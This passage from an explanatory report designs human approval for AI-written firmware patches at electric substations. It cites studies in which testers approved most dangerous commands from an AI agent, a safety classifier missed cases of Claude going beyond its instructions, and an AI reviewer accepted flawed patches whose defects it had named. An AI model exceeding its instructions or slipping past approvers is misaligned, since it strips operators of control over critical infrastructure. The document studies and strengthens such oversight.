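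More troubling, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

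Anthropic designed this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A substation engineer has more reason to read carefully. The decline over a session is still a good argument against asking anyone for dozens of signatures a day. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so people seem to review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

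The classifier is not a substitute for an engineer's review either. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote then that the classifier should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still advises users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. That may be sensible for someone who is watching and can undo the work, but undoing it is harder in a substation.

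### Reviewing AI-written code

None of these experiments had people approve patches. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, warns that developers who stop reading generated code also stop making the judgements that reading involves. It quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, as saying that the AI tools that helped fix more than a hundred problems in curl still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

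People can find subtle errors in AI-written code, as the experts who checked the AI Cyber Challenge patches did. But those experts expected errors and had about a week for each tool's patches. A manager with 20 minutes and a summary that reads "all tests passed" has far less time and less reason to look for errors.

AI reviewers could help a signer read a patch, but their verdicts can be unreliable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model at a high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour that the patch got wrong. A signer should therefore read an AI reviewer's concerns and ignore its verdict.

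### What a catch rate is worth

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of submitted patches are wrong. If an approver catches 60% of those, 2% of all submissions are wrong patches that still get installed. Under heavy load the same approver might catch only 20%, which raises the figure to 4%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would be 4.3%.

It is unclear how much a heavy workload lowers the rate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, finds that earlier research is divided on whether time pressure increases automation bias. The testers did worse with repetition, which a utility can control more easily than time pressure.

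The earlier cost comparison gives a rough idea of how long it is worth waiting for a signature. By its figures for a tested patch, a sign-off that catches 60% of failures saves 0.12 units per RTU, and one that catches 20% saves 0.04.

| RTU | Longest worthwhile delay if the approver catches 60% | If the approver catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, behind the 80% shield | 30 days | 10 days |
| Isolated, no shield | 6 days | 2 days |
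| On the internet, behind the 80% shield | 14 hours | 5 hours |

Advocates of autonomous patching are right about the case in the last row, where waiting a week for human approval does more harm than good. For isolated controllers, which should be the normal case, review by even a mediocre approver justifies a delay of a few days.

### Who signs, and how often

The invented utility splits the decision in two, because judging a patch and judging the day's conditions take different knowledge.

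- **Release of a version.** The asset owner's representative, a manager who answers for the substations, and the protection engineer both sign. In a plant, a process engineer would take the second place. They sign once for each firmware version, after reading the evidence file.
- **Installation on a given day.** The control-room operator signs for that day's group of RTUs. The operator cannot approve a version that the other two have not released, and they cannot overrule a refusal.

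Each daily approval covers up to four remote terminal units (RTUs), so the four groups need at least 21 approvals in total, and nobody has to sign 80 times. The vendor supplies evidence, but neither the vendor nor the AI system signs.

### The page they see

Each signer sees one page, backed by the full evidence file. A program separate from the patching system fills in the page from the original records. Failed, skipped and missing tests appear at the top because a reader in a hurry most needs to see them. The rest of the page covers the file's hash, the target devices, the worst outcome, today's grid conditions and the rollback.

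The page leaves out the AI system's recommendation. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) argues that people rely too heavily on recommendations when the system has done all the observing and judging for them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) suggests that judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment reduces errors when that assessment is wrong, but doesn't eliminate them. In the experiment, 150 members of the public judged criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. When its assessment was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged the case before seeing it were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

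The benefit mostly disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and could revise their verdicts. Only 43.2% then gave the right answer, which was not reliably better than the 34.2% in the other group. People also did worse judging without the advice when it was correct.

The utility therefore has its signers record their answers before they see any concerns raised by AI reviewers. These concerns may turn an approval into a refusal, but never the reverse. A long explanation from the patching system is unlikely to serve the same purpose. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components, but they could not repeat the result for automation that carried out procedures itself.

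"Is the patch safe?" is a poor question, because anyone can answer yes without reading further. The signers have to answer these in their own words:

1. Asset owner: What do we risk by waiting another four weeks?
2. Asset owner: Which part of the patch has the weakest evidence, and why is that acceptable?
3. Protection engineer: If the patch is wrong, what could this device do during a fault, and what would still clear the fault?
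4. Protection engineer: Which outputs must the crew disconnect first?
5. Operator: Can I do without this substation for 13 minutes today, and for the rest of the shift if the rollback fails?
6. Operator: Who is on site, and how do I reach them?

### Making refusal easy

The form defaults to "refuse", an unanswered form counts as a refusal, and the operator does not have to give a reason. The planner books a spare maintenance window in advance, so a refusal delays the patch by a few days without disrupting the whole programme. Managers do not hold refusals against an engineer or offer a bonus for finishing early.

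If the signers never refuse a patch, the patches may all be good, or the signers may not be reading the sheets. The utility can find out by occasionally submitting a sheet with a planted error, such as a skipped storm test. The gate must hold a record of which sheets are false so that it never installs from them. Bahner and colleagues' result suggests that the planted errors should include wrong conclusions as well as missing information, since experience of one kind of failure did not protect people against the other.

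Ten planted sheets a year give only a rough estimate of the signers' catch rate. If they catch six, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88% at 95% confidence. Even so, catching none of the ten would be a clear warning.

### When one signature is not enough

Two signers who each catch 60% of wrong patches would together miss 16% of them if their mistakes were independent (0.4 × 0.4). If 5% of patches are wrong, then 0.8% of all patches would be wrong and still get through. If both signers rely on the same misleading summary, they will miss much the same patches, and that share will stay near 2%, about the same as with one signer. The second signer should therefore work from the records and not see the first signer's answers.

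Every release needs two signatures. A day's installation needs the protection engineer's signature as well as the operator's in any of these cases:

- The site is one of the 12 where the loss of all breakers would exceed the grid's limits.
- The device is a protection relay or part of a redundant pair.
- The crew wants to depart from the tested procedure.
- Someone has asked to shorten a watch period.

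### When an approval expires

Anthropic found that its classifier had detected the danger in most of the dangerous actions it missed, but had misjudged whether the user had agreed to them. A user who asks an agent to clean up some work has not agreed to everything the agent might do, and approving one action does not approve the next similar one. The same mistake is easy to make with a patch, so each approval applies to one file, a list of devices and a set of conditions.

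| What changes | Example | What happens to the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The patch | The vendor rebuilds version 4.2.2, and the hash changes | The release and all daily approvals end |
| The target | A crew has replaced the RTU with a spare of revision C | The daily approval ends for that RTU |
| The grid | A line trips, or the forecast now includes a storm | The daily approval ends |
| The evidence | A patched RTU restarts unexpectedly elsewhere | Both stop until the engineer has looked into it |
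| The time | The window closes | The daily approval ends |

The gate checks these conditions again immediately before it sends the file. Once the restart has begun, the rollback triggers apply instead, because cancelling halfway could leave the RTU in a worse state.

### Signing keys and mode switches

A policy requiring prior approval is only a request unless the equipment enforces it. Each signer has a private cryptographic key on a smart card that never leaves their possession. To approve, the signer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the card signs a short record containing the firmware's hash, the RTUs' serial numbers and the time limit. Changing a single digit of a serial number in the record makes the signature invalid. The gate checks the signatures and uses its RTU credentials only if it has the right ones.

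Most remote terminal units (RTUs) can check only the vendor's signature, so the gate has to block any firmware the utility hasn't signed. The RTUs must then accept firmware only from the gate or from a crew on site, and must have no forgotten default account like the one the attackers used in Poland.

A signer could still approve the wrong thing if malware showed one page on the screen and sent another to the card. The signing computer should therefore be separate from the patching system and from the office network. CISA and its partners recommend that logs identify AI systems separately from people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell a person's approval from an action the AI system took through that person's account.

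Many PLCs have a key-operated mode switch on the front. In the "run" position, the controller runs its program and blocks changes to it. The "program" position allows changes, and the "remote" position lets engineering software set the mode. After the sign-off, the crew turns the key to allow changes, installs the patch, then turns the key back to "run" and removes it. In the 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, attackers loaded malicious code onto safety controllers whose key was in the "program" position.

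On some models, the firmware reads the switch's position, so a firmware flaw might let an update bypass the switch. The switch also may not block every kind of update. Many RTUs have no such switch, but the utility can leave their maintenance port unplugged or use a jumper inside the cabinet if the vendor provides one.

### Emergencies and approval in advance

If attackers started exploiting the parser flaw at three in the morning, installing new firmware on 80 RTUs at the normal rate would take days. Even an AI system with full authority could not finish quickly without restarting many RTUs at once. Isolation is faster, so advance approval is most useful for tested actions that reduce exposure, affect little else and are easy to undo.

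| Action | Approved in advance? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all installations | Yes | Any operator or program may do it |
| Disconnect a remote-maintenance modem | Yes | The control room does not depend on it |
| Switch on the tested length filter | Yes | Exactly the rule that engineers tested |
| Return an unconfirmed RTU to version 4.2.0 | Yes | Once per installation |
| Cut a substation off from the control centre | No | The operator decides |
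| Install firmware or remove the filter | No | Normal or emergency sign-off |

The AI system may start the first three through the gate, since delay is the main danger there. It should tell the operator at once, because even a filter can block a legitimate command.

For an emergency installation, the operator and the on-call protection engineer both sign. They use a shorter sign-off page, but the hash check, the tested rollback and the rule of patching one remote terminal unit first still apply. An engineer who is away from the control room must sign with their own card from a secure laptop. The approval lasts four hours in the invented case, and the asset owner reviews it the next working day.

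The owner can also sign some decisions ahead of time. For example, the release could state that if CISA lists the flaw as exploited, the watch periods fall from two weeks to one day. This lets the owner think through difficult decisions without time pressure. The operator still signs for each day, because nobody can know grid conditions in advance.

### What the rules require

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries supports compulsory human approval but does not impose it. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology unless a person is in the loop. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and that people remain responsible for physical safety. AI recommendations can go through an owner's existing change process. Where AI changes control logic directly, CISA recommends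 points at which a person has to intervene.

The guidance is voluntary and covers AI systems used in OT. It applies to an AI system that installs patches on RTUs but hardly applies to firmware that a vendor's AI system wrote in an office, even though a mistake in that firmware would have the same effect.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for these infrastructure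 systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 may not apply to a patching system, because under Recital 55 of the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An AI system that only repairs security flaws could well fall under that exception, but the case would be weaker for one that also adjusts control logic or protection settings. Owners should get legal advice before relying on the recital, which helps to interpret the law but does not have the force of an article.

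The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, where applicable, to provide automatic security updates that are on by default, with an easy way to opt out. Recital 56 makes an exception for products whose users would not expect automatic updates, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. Manufacturers must still tell users about flaws and supply updates without delay. They must also keep security updates separate from new features where technically feasible, which should make a patch much easier to review. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, and products sold before then are mostly exempt unless they are substantially modified.

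None of this requires the hypothetical utility to let a vendor update its RTUs automatically, nor does it clearly require three signatures. The utility has to justify its procedure based on the evidence.

### The completed approval sheet

The asset owner and the protection engineer have released version 4.2.2. The operator's first sheet, for a Tuesday, expired at 7:10 that morning when a neighbouring line tripped. The utility issued a new sheet for Thursday, and all the details on it are fictional.

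| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Not yet proven | No RTU has run this version in a live substation; the longest bench run is 21 days |
| Change | Firmware 4.2.0 to 4.2.2, written by an AI system; vendor's signature valid, hash matches the tested file |
| Target | One revision B RTU at a small substation; serial number and present version read that morning |
| Reason | Parser flaw; no known attacks; RTU isolated, with the length filter working |
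| Closest test result | Longest pass under storm load 42 ms, watchdog limit 50 ms |
| Worst outcome | RTU opens every breaker; that morning's grid study stays within limits |
| Grid | Mild weekday, line back in service, no storm forecast through Friday |
| Rollback | Version 4.2.0 in slot A, ten-minute timer tested, counter still at 7, crew and spare on site |
| Asset owner | "Waiting four weeks adds little risk behind the filter, but we learn nothing. The weak point is long running time, so we start with one." Signed |
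| Protection engineer | "The relays clear faults without this RTU. No outputs need disconnecting at this site." Signed |
| Operator | "I can spare it all shift. Two people on site, and I have called them both." Signed |
| Valid | Thursday, 10:00 to 12:00, for this RTU only |

The sheet supports installing version 4.2.2 on one RTU that Thursday. The other 79 stay on version 4.2.0 behind the filter. Updating the next four requires a new sheet after the two-week watch.
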